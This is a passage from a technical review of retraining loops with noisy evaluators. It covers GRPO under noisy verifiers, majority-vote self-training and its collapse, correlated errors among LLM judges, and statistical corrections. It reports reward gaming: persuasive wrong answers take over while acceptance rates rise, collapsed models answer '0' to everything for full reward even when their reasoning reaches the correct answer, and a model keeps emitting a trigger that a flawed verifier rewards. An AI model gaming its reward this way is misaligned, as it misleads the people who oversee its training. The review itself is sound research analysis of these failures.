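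Later work finds limits to this protection. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), some curators deliberately make misleading choices, and adding a limited amount of real data doesn't defend against them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that preferences are fixed. If people's tastes adapt to what the model shows them, the possible end points of training change, because the verifier also responds to the model.

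### When noise only slows learning

A more hopeful result comes from reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where a verifier can test each answer. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether a noisy verifier changes the outcome of training or only its speed.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common training method for language models. For each question, the model writes several answers, and each gets a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

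Let p be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Their difference, J = TPR − FPR, is Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

1. The verifier accepts a share q = TPR − Jp of all answers, so the reward has standard deviation σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)).
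2. After standardization, correct answers have an average reward of Jp/σ(p), and wrong answers have an average of −J(1 − p)/σ(p). The gap between them is J/σ(p).
3. This gap changes the log-odds of a wrong answer at a rate proportional to −p(1 − p)J/σ(p). A change in the log-odds in turn changes p by a factor of p(1 − p).

With η as the learning rate, the result is

dp/dt = −ηJp²(1 − p)²/σ(p).

Every factor except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1. If J is above 0, p therefore falls towards 0 and the model learns to answer correctly, even if the verifier is often mistaken. If J is 0, training has no systematic effect on p, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1, so nearly all answers end up wrong. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a verifier with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

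The slowdown can be much greater near the end of training. p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Reducing the share of wrong answers from 1% to 0.01% therefore multiplies the training time by 100 in the second case, instead of 10.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on 10,239 programming problems. They ran each program on a set of tests and flipped the result at random with chosen probabilities. The table gives the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on the first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

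| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The experiment clearly shows the change of direction at J = 0. The model improves even with a verifier that rejects 70% of correct programs. There is less support for the claim that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy, since the noisy runs were still well behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would have caught up.

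The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because of σ(p). At the initial accuracy, the formula predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast when the verifier's errors are rejecting correct programs as when they are accepting wrong ones. Most programs were wrong at first, so a verifier that accepts 70% of the wrong ones mixes the few correct programs with many false successes. The predicted order matches the results, although the formula describes a single problem and the table averages over many.

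Many training runs add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which this experiment left out. Rad and colleagues show that with the penalty, p settles at a value above 0 that depends on J. Noise then affects the end point as well as the speed.

### Two kinds of wrong answer

In Yi and colleagues' theorem, a slightly biased verifier leads the model away from the truth, whereas in Rad and colleagues' analysis, a very noisy verifier still leads it to correct answers. These results are compatible because each loop moves the model towards whatever the verifier accepts most often. In the regression model, the verifier most often accepts the output of a model at θ_c. Curators most often accept the output they like best. In the two-class model, J > 0 exactly when the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

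But in the two-class model, all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance. Suppose instead that a verifier accepts 70% of correct answers, 80% of persuasive wrong answers and 10% of clumsy wrong answers. At the start, 30% of the model's answers are correct, 10% are persuasive but wrong, and 60% are clumsy and wrong. The verifier then accepts 20% of wrong answers overall, so J is 0.5, well above zero. If the owner retrains the model on the accepted answers each round, each kind's share is multiplied by its acceptance rate and divided by the overall acceptance rate.

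| Round | Correct | Persuasive but wrong | Clumsy and wrong | Accepted by the verifier | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 35% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 60% | 23% | 17% | 62% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 68% | 29% | 3% | 71% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 61% | 39% | 0% | 74% | −0.10 |
| 10 | 44% | 56% | 0% | 76% | −0.10 |
| 20 | 17% | 83% | 0% | 78% | −0.10 |
| 30 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 79% | −0.10 |

Accuracy more than doubles in two rounds as the clumsy wrong answers disappear. After that, the ratio of persuasive wrong answers to correct ones grows by a factor of 8/7 each round, and the persuasive answers eventually replace the correct ones. The verifier's error rates for each kind of answer stay fixed, but J turns negative because the remaining wrong answers are the ones the verifier tends to accept. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so an owner who tracked it would think the model was improving the whole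 time.

Making persuasive wrong answers rarer at the start only delays the point at which they overtake the correct ones. If they began as one in a million, this would take about 95 rounds. In practice, the owner might stop long before then, and training can't reinforce a persuasive wrong answer that the model never produces.

Rad and colleagues have a general version with many kinds of correct and wrong answers, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes a condition they call block symmetry. Under that condition, every wrong answer has the same expected reward, so the verifier must accept all of them at the same rate. Their underlying equation for GRPO doesn't need block symmetry. If we apply it to the example, the correct answers first climb higher, to more than 80%, because GRPO favours answers that are already common, but the persuasive wrong answers still take over in the end.

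They also allow the error rates to change during training and treat J as the direction of learning at each moment. This reading of J is sound, but it weakens their advice to measure J early, because a positive value at the start doesn't guarantee one later. The loop ends with correct answers only if the verifier accepts them more often than every kind of wrong answer the model can produce, and an average over the model's current wrong answers doesn't establish that.

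The coding experiment couldn't reveal this problem because the researchers flipped each result independently, so no kind of wrong program had a lasting advantage. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the errors that spread to new questions were mainly those with a pattern.

Real test suites make the same errors repeatedly. A wrong program that passes a fixed set of tests will pass every time, just as a correct one does. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct, 10% are wrong but pass all the tests, and 60% fail. J is initially 0.86. One round of retraining on accepted programs removes those that fail and leaves 75% correct. J is then 0, and further rounds don't change the model, apart from sampling error.

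## Majority vote as a substitute for correct labels

An owner who has no verifier can still compare a model's answers with each other. Correct solutions to a maths problem all end in the same result, while mistakes tend to scatter, so the most common of many answers is usually more reliable than a single one. Majority-vote training treats that answer as the label. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, repeat four steps:

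1. Draw a batch of questions and have the current model answer each one many times. Most of their runs used 16 questions per batch and 32 answers per question.
2. Take the most common final answer to each question as its label.
3. Give every answer that matches the label a reward of 1, and every other answer 0.
4. Update the model with one step of reinforcement learning, then start again.

Models write all the labels, as with classifiers trained on their own labels. In the coin example, an evaluator who deferred completely left every model unchanged. A vote has a stronger effect because it gives the whole label to the most common answer, however narrow its lead.

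### One question with three answers

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, A, on 35% of its attempts at a question, and wrong answers B and C on 45% and 20%. With many attempts, B wins the vote, so only B earns a reward. The learning rate determines how quickly B's share grows. In the table, each round doubles the odds of the rewarded answer.

| Round | B (wrong), also the average reward | A (correct) | C (wrong) |
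|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 62.1% | 24.1% | 13.8% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

B's lead grows every round, so B keeps winning the majority vote and its share approaches 1. The same happens to whichever answer starts out most common, whether or not it is correct. If B had been correct, training would have been a complete success, but the owner would have seen the same rewards.

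Once the model always gives the same answer, every attempt gets a reward of 1. GRPO, the training method described in the previous section, subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves zero for every attempt, so the rewards no longer change the model. Full agreement on A, B or C is therefore a fixed point, whether or not that answer is correct. With only a few attempts per vote, A might win some rounds by luck, but B is still more likely to win.

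An even easier way for a model to earn the reward is to give every question the same answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that answered "0" to every maths problem would receive the full reward under majority voting.

### Wrong majorities on hard questions

If training affected each question separately, as in this example, the model would end up giving each question the answer that was most common at the start. The final accuracy would then equal the accuracy of the initial vote.

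The accuracy of majority votes falls steeply as questions get harder. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured it for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, the most common of 64 answers was wrong for 25% of all problems and 49% of the 134 hardest. On the problems they used for training, the most common of 16 answers was wrong about 66% of the time. This last figure may overstate the difference from MATH-500, because the votes were smaller and about a third of the attempts had no readable final answer. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, also found that wrong majorities became sharply more common with difficulty across three maths benchmarks.

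Majority voting still helps on hard questions. On the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, a single answer from Qwen3-4B-Base was right 18.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right about 50% of the time. But a model trained on hard problems with the majority vote as the label will be rewarded for wrong answers on a large share of them.

### Gains followed by collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems from other sources. For each training set, vote training at its best roughly doubled the model's accuracy, and for two of the sets it matched training on correct labels.

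The third set was DAPO, which has 17,398 difficult problems. Accuracy initially rose about as fast as with correct labels, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell. With correct labels, it kept improving gradually. The fall coincided with a sudden jump in agreement. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Longer training on MATH, one of the other sets, caused a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

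Rahman and colleagues saw the same thing in April 2026 when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. Accuracy improved temporarily, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, one question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, and another asked for the top speed of a wheel slowed by friction. The model's written reasoning reached the correct answers, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. It earned full reward each time because all its other attempts also ended in 0. The model could evidently still solve the problems, but after training its final answers no longer followed from its reasoning.

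In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only models specialized in mathematics gained from majority voting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose. They prevented this failure by first training a base version of the Llama model on worked reasoning, and the gains were larger when the model had also been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

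Voting needs no labels, so some owners train models on the same questions they want answered. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this in *From the Inside Out*, using Qwen2.5-7B and problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. Agreement reached its ceiling much sooner than with correct labels, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. Across three benchmarks, the model averaged 33.2% before training, 51.6% after training on votes and 78.7% after training on correct labels. The last figure is an upper bound because that model was trained on its own test questions with the correct answers.

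*Co-rewarding* (2025) tracked the accuracy of the votes and found that it declined sharply in three Qwen models. *TEMPO* attributes the early plateaus to a reward that drifts as the model changes. Liao and colleagues found that training on majority votes lowered a small model's accuracy on logic puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%. In each puzzle, the model must identify which, if any, of two characters always lie, so there are only four possible answers and mistakes can be spread over only three wrong ones.

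### Why a wrong vote can do little harm

Vote training's successes are harder to explain than its collapses. Wilson and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which it raised the accuracy of one model's 64-answer vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, which couldn't happen if every question kept its initial majority answer. In their own training run, Qwen3-4B-Base started with a wrong majority on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of vote training on other problems, 13 of the 66 (about 20%) had a correct majority, whereas a new sample of answers alone would have corrected 7%. Only 3 of the other 68, which started with a correct majority, changed to a wrong one.

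They attribute this to questions sharing the model's parameters. Each training step applies the sum of the updates from all the questions in the batch. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch of their run, 76 of the questions they analysed had a wrong majority, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those. Wrong labels therefore do lasting harm only if many of them push the parameters in the same direction.

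To make this precise, they compare the update from votes, g_vote, with the update that correct labels would give for the same answers, g_correct:

g_vote = (1 − h) × g_correct + m.

Here h is the shrinkage, the fraction of the correct update that the votes fail to deliver. The vector m is the misdirection, which is at right angles to the correct update. If R is the length of m divided by the length of g_correct, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

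(1 − h)/√((1 − h)² + R²).

Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so it mainly costs time. Misdirection changes what the model learns.

Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how the errors add up. A hundred steps of equal length in unrelated directions end, on average, about ten steps from the start. A hundred steps in the same direction end a hundred steps away. Suppose a fraction w of the B questions in a batch have wrong labels, and each error is as long as a typical question's correct update. The formula from Wilson and colleagues then becomes

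R² = w × [1 + (wB − 1)a_err]/[1 + (B − 1)a_cor],

where a_err is the average alignment between the errors from two questions and a_cor is the same for their correct updates. The next table assumes that half the labels are wrong and that a_cor is 0.02, close to what they measured on questions with a correct majority.

| Questions per batch | R if errors are unrelated | Cosine | R if errors align as much as correct updates do | Cosine |
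|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Even a small alignment between pairs matters in a large batch because there are so many pairs. With half the labels wrong in both cases, a large enough batch removes the misdirection if the errors are unrelated, but R never falls below 0.5 if they share a direction.

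### The measurements on five models

Wilson and colleagues tested whether real votes behave this way. They recorded a compressed gradient for every answer a model gave, which let them calculate the update that any reward would produce from the same answers. Two correct-label updates point in somewhat different directions if they come from different questions, so they split the questions in half and checked whether a vote update from one half agreed with a correct-label update from the other as closely as the two halves' correct-label updates agreed with each other. They also estimated what the cosine between the vote and correct-label updates would be with an unlimited number of questions.

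| Model | Cosine between two correct-label updates | Cosine between vote and correct-label updates | Estimate for unlimited questions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
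| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

A true cosine can't exceed 1, so the estimates above 1 reflect sampling error. In all five models, the average update from majority-vote labels pointed in the same direction as the update from correct labels, as far as the data could show. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from different questions were no more aligned than updates from a purely random reward.

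They then flipped some of the correct rewards for answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version they flipped rewards at random, and in the other they flipped the same share by penalizing the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones.

| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine with the correct update, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
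| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips at rate ρ multiply the average update by 1 − 2ρ, the same factor by which they shrink a least-squares fit. At 30%, the update keeps its direction and 40% of its length. The length rule pushes the model to write less on every question, and at 30% it turns the update slightly away from the correct one. Yue and Vance's training runs showed the same difference between random and patterned wrong rewards.

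These measurements are strong evidence that a high rate of wrong votes needn't ruin an update. But they leave out questions that a model always or never answered correctly, because correct labels produce no update there. Majority votes often still produce one, especially on questions too hard for the model. When Wilson and colleagues included those questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The estimated cosine for an unlimited number of questions stayed near 1, at 0.985, so the extra misdirection also seems to consist mostly of unrelated errors.

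### Good updates and bad outcomes

Wilson and colleagues describe this equivalence as local, meaning that it concerns the next update from a given model. They found it at the checkpoints where they could measure it reliably. Yet two training runs that used the same questions in the same order produced models with different accuracy. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the 64-answer vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote labels and to 84.5% with correct labels. Single-answer accuracy rose by much closer amounts, 24 percentage points with vote labels and 26 with correct labels. Vote training had mainly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would otherwise have reached by voting. Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap, so misdirection within each step can't fully explain it.

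Part of the reason may be that errors from successive steps are slightly related. Over nine steps, the average cosine between errors from different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for correct updates. The total error therefore grew a little faster than it would in a random walk, but much more slowly than the total of the correct updates. This suggests that the correct updates should continue to outweigh the errors while the model still has a lot to learn. The correct updates presumably shrink once the model has learned what it can from the questions, but the errors may not shrink with them.

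Repeating questions makes this worse. Errors on different questions may be unrelated, but a wrong majority on one question will probably be the same when that question is repeated. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate this way, but their own run couldn't test it because 26 steps of 256 questions covered less than a quarter of their 29,000 problems. Rahman and colleagues used only 1,024 questions in their voting experiments. At 64 questions per step, their model would have trained on each one about 30 times before it collapsed. Yang and colleagues trained their model on the AIME, which has only 30 problems, so it repeated each one even more often.

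Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports this account. They replaced some correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer to the same question, the label a wrong majority vote would give. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of labels replaced. Llama models got noticeably worse at 50%, although their training rewards in maths were nearly as high as with correct labels. The Llama models seem to have memorized the wrong answers. The cancellation that Wilson and colleagues describe works only while a model learns something common to many questions, and with enough repetition a model can learn each label separately.

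Repetition doesn't explain the collapse on DAPO, however. At 16 questions per step, 600 steps cover 9,600 questions, so accuracy began to fall before the model had completed one pass. The small batches may have contributed. Wilson and colleagues estimated for three models that it took between 37 and 66 questions for the shared part of the correct update to outweigh the parts specific to each question. But errors can cancel over successive small batches, so batch size is unlikely to be the full explanation.

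A habit that applies to every question is a more plausible cause. Suppose a model answers "0" by reflex on a share z of its attempts, whatever the question. On the rest it is right with probability c, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and its other mistakes are all different. "0" wins the vote on every question where z is larger than (1 − z)c. On those questions, a small increase in z raises the expected reward by 1 per unit, and on the others it lowers the expected reward by c per unit. With t = z/(1 − z), the average effect over all questions is

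t − (1 − t²)/2,

which is zero when z is about 0.29. Below that value, voting suppresses the reflex. Above it, each increase in z wins "0" more votes, and the reflex takes over even on questions the model could answer. If the questions are harder, with c between 0 and 0.5, the critical value of z falls to about 0.11. Correct labels would suppress the reflex at any value, unless "0" happened to be the right answer very often.

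In this example, the wrong votes do little harm while scattered but become coherent once the same answer wins on many questions. That would explain why accuracy can rise for hundreds of steps before a sudden collapse, and why hard problems and weaker models are more vulnerable. It doesn't explain how a reflex reaches the critical value. Wilson and colleagues saw the randomness of their vote-trained model's output rise sharply after step 15, but they didn't analyse that stage. This rise may or may not be an early form of the random text that Shafayat and colleagues found after their collapse.

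The coherence of errors therefore explains well what one update does and what a collapsed model has learned, but measuring it at the start of a run doesn't predict how the run will end. For example, the first vote update for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had an estimated cosine of 0.997 with the correct update, but the model got worse at maths in the longer vote training by Rahman and colleagues.

Freezing the labels would stop them from drifting with the model, but when Wilson and colleagues labelled their step-20 model's answers with the original model's majorities, these labels delivered only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for fresh votes, even though they were almost as accurate (33% correct compared with 35%). Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping before the collapse. They recommend deciding when to stop by checking accuracy on a small set of questions with correct labels, because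 agreement rises during both the improvement and the decline.

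## What it takes to restore convergence to the target

An owner can use a small set of correct labels to decide when to stop training, and also to measure the evaluator's error and subtract it before each refit. Other remedies need different outside information, such as the evaluator's error rates, second opinions, or a steady supply of correct labels to mix into the training data.

### Subtracting the error that an audit finds

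*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general way to combine a few true labels with many cheap ones. Suppose an owner wants to know the average outcome in a population. The owner has recorded labels r for a large number of cases, and both r and the true label y for a separate random sample, the audit. The estimate is

average of r over the large set + average of (y − r) over the audit.

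The first average contains the evaluator's error, and the second (the "rectifier") removes it, so the estimate is right on average however biased the evaluator is. A good evaluator makes y − r zero for most cases, so a small audit is enough. With a poor evaluator, the result can be noisier than an estimate from the audited cases alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying r by a weight λ in both averages and choosing λ from the data. At λ = 0, the owner ignores the recorded labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ.

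*Statistical Inference under Performativity* extends the method to retraining. In each round the owner fits the model that minimizes

λ × (average loss on the recorded labels) + average over the audit of (loss on the true label − λ × loss on the recorded label).

The proof assumes the conditions of the contraction theorem, including ε below γ/β, some technical conditions, and a new random sample with true labels from D(θ_t) in every round. Each round's model is then approximately normally distributed around the model that RRM would reach with correct labels for everyone. The loop therefore moves toward the true stable point, with a sampling error that depends on the size of the labeled samples.

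The paper tests this on a simulated regression with 2,000 machine-labelled cases per round, whose labels were 0.2 too low on average. With larger audits, the 90% confidence regions contained their target about 90% of the time, and choosing λ from the data made them narrowest. The feedback was very weak (ε was about 0.02), so the simulation doesn't show how large an audit a strongly responsive population would need.

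The audit must also be a random sample. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, found that when the chance of having a true label depends on the missing outcome, every method they tried was biased, even the one that used only true labels. A lender would therefore have to accept some applicants at random before it could audit repayment. Song and colleagues also warn against auditing a labelling model on its own training cases, because this makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

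### The size of the audit

For the biased coin, with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, the best fit is the average of (label − 1/2)X. The audit must estimate the average of (recorded label − true label)X, which is the evaluator's error b. Suppose the owner audits once, subtracts the estimate in every round, and wants the stable point to be within 0.01 of the truth at one standard error.

1. A mistake in the estimate of b moves the stable point by that mistake divided by 1 − ε, which is 0.75. The standard error of the estimate can therefore be at most 0.0075.
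2. Suppose the evaluator and the truth disagree on 10% of cases. The audited quantity is +1 or −1 for those cases and 0 for the rest, so its variance is at most 0.10.
3. With n audited cases the standard error is √(0.10/n). Setting this to 0.0075 gives n = 0.10/0.0075², or about 1,800.

For 95% confidence instead of one standard error, the owner would need to audit about 6,800 cases. This number is proportional to 1/(1 − ε)², so it rises quickly as feedback gets stronger. At ε = 0.9, the owner would need 100,000 cases even for one standard error.

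These figures assume there are enough recorded labels to make their own sampling error negligible. Without the recorded labels, the owner would need about 3,200 audited cases instead of 1,800. With b = 0.05, the best choice of λ lowers the requirement to about 1,600. This fits a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) that the share of labels saved is roughly the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. Here the predictions are the recorded labels, which explain about half of that variance.

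### When to audit again

One audit is enough if the error b never changes. But the error may depend on the deployed model, as in the earlier example where the evaluator leaned towards the model by 0.10θ, μ was 0.25 and the true feedback was 0.15. The true stable point is 0.294. A first audit at θ = 0 finds no error, so the loop still converges to 0.333. A second audit at 0.333 finds an error of 0.033, and subtracting it moves the stable point to 0.289. A third audit at 0.289 moves it to 0.295. An owner who audits every round avoids converging to the wrong points first, because each refit then matches the true labels apart from sampling error.

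An evaluator with fixed habits may need new audits too. In the display-feature example, its average error rises from 0 to 0.5 once people respond.

If the owner runs a new audit each round, each can be smaller than a single audit reused throughout. A reused audit's sampling error enters every refit in the same direction, and the feedback magnifies it. With new audits, the errors are independent and partly cancel. For the coin, about 1,070 cases per round would keep the model's typical distance from the stable point at 0.01. From the second round onwards, though, the total number of cases audited exceeds what the single audit would need.

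Automatic verifiers seem to need repeated audits. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors in language model training. In one, a verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. That study compared different models instead of following one through training, and Gupta and Joshi note that few studies have directly measured how verifier errors change as a model trains.

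### Correcting for known error rates

If the owner knows how often the evaluator makes each kind of mistake, there is no need to audit every new population. Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss uses these rates to recover the loss on true labels. The equivalent for a simple average is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from epidemiology, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models that grade other models:

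true share of positives = (recorded share − FPR)/J,

where FPR is the false positive rate and J is Youden's index (TPR − FPR), as before. This reverses the compression that random errors cause: with both error rates at 20%, a recorded share of 44% becomes a true share of 40%. With more than two classes, *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) does the same by inverting the matrix of error probabilities.

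This correction is useful in a loop because it remains valid when the share of true positives changes, provided the evaluator treats true positives and true negatives as before, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this in a test that varied the share, where the correction's bias averaged less than 0.007. That paper's own method, which learns what each score means from one population, was off by as much as 0.14.

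Misjudging the evaluator's error rates moves the stable point. Suppose the coin's evaluator flips each label with probability 0.1, but the owner corrects for a different rate. If k is the true value of J divided by the assumed value, each refit maps θ to k(μ + εθ), and the stable point is kμ/(1 − kε).

| Assumed flip rate | k | Contraction factor | Stable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
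| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.229 |
| 0.10 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.267 |
| 0.15 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.320 |
| 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.400 |

Assuming too high a flip rate is worse than assuming too low a rate by the same amount, and under strong feedback it can stop the loop from converging. With μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.8, correct labels lead to a stable point at 0.25. If the owner assumes a flip rate of 0.2, the contraction factor becomes 1.07, and a model starting from zero reaches its upper limit of 0.5 in seven rounds. With uncorrected labels, it would have settled at 0.11. *Label Noise* (2023) found that image classifiers overfit when the assumed rate was too low and underfit when it was too high.

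In a retraining loop, every refit produces a new model, and rates measured for an earlier model may be wrong for the new one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that when rates are reused, any difference in the judge's behaviour between models enters the estimate divided by J. On biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's, and reusing the rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

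El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, applied the correction while training language models. GRPO standardizes rewards, which would cancel the correction, so they also changed what GRPO divides by. When they made a verifier accept 30% of wrong answers and reject 40% of correct ones, a small Qwen model reached 62.2% on school maths problems without the correction and 68.3% with it, compared with 74.3% without noise. With real reward models, the correction raised accuracy by at most 6.7 points, from 52.5% to 59.2%. To estimate the error rates, they set aside a fifth of the problems and made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. A verifier may well catch these edits more easily than a model's own mistakes.

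The correction assumes that, given the true label, errors occur at random. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the wrong labels were the trained model's own wrong answers, and a version of the correction failed even with the true error rates. They found no test of either main correction against an error that a model could learn to exploit.

### Asking several evaluators

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene showed how to estimate evaluators' error rates without true labels. Their method needs several labels for each case.

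1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each evaluator's error rates.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for each case, giving more weight to reliable evaluators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

How often evaluators agree with each other carries information about their accuracy. Suppose three evaluators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on a yes/no question, with both answers equally common and both kinds of mistake equally likely. If their mistakes are independent, the first and second agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. These three agreement rates are enough to recover the three accuracies, assuming that each evaluator is better than chance.

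Step 3 multiplies the evaluators' probabilities, which is correct only if their errors are independent given the true label. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states this assumption when it applies the method to language-model judges. Suppose the second and third evaluators share some mistakes and therefore agree on 80% of cases instead of 62%, with everything else unchanged. The method then estimates the accuracies as 75%, 97% and 82%. It ranks the best evaluator last because it treats the other two's agreement on shared mistakes as evidence that they are accurate.

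Language models violate the assumption badly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

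In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) expresses this loss as a number of independent votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, slightly below the 72.0% of a plain majority vote. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

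Better judges don't solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91% to 93% of comparisons between two responses. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones increased the number of effective votes, but the three leading models alone still had the most accurate majority vote on that benchmark. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to measure shared errors and choose a voting rule, which again requires true labels.

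### Mixing correct labels into the training data

An owner with some true labels could also just add them to the training data. In the display-feature example, if the owner replaces a random share π of the recorded labels with true ones, the average label for given features becomes

πq + (1 − π)(q + bg) = q + (1 − π)bg.

The refit therefore puts a weight of (1 − π)b on g.

| Share of true labels, π | Weight on g | True squared error after people respond |
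|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.118 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.022 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The true error falls much faster than the weight because people's response weakens too, but it reaches zero only when every label is true. Subtracting the error from the recorded labels uses the same information far better. The recorded label minus the true one is exactly bg here, so an owner who knew the form of the error could calculate b from a single audited case where g is not zero.

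Evidence from language models also suggests that mixing in accurate rewards doesn't remove the incentive to exploit inaccurate ones. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing a trigger, and a perfect verifier replaced it at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth step allowed slow progress where training had otherwise stalled. When the flaw would have caused a collapse, preventing it required the perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

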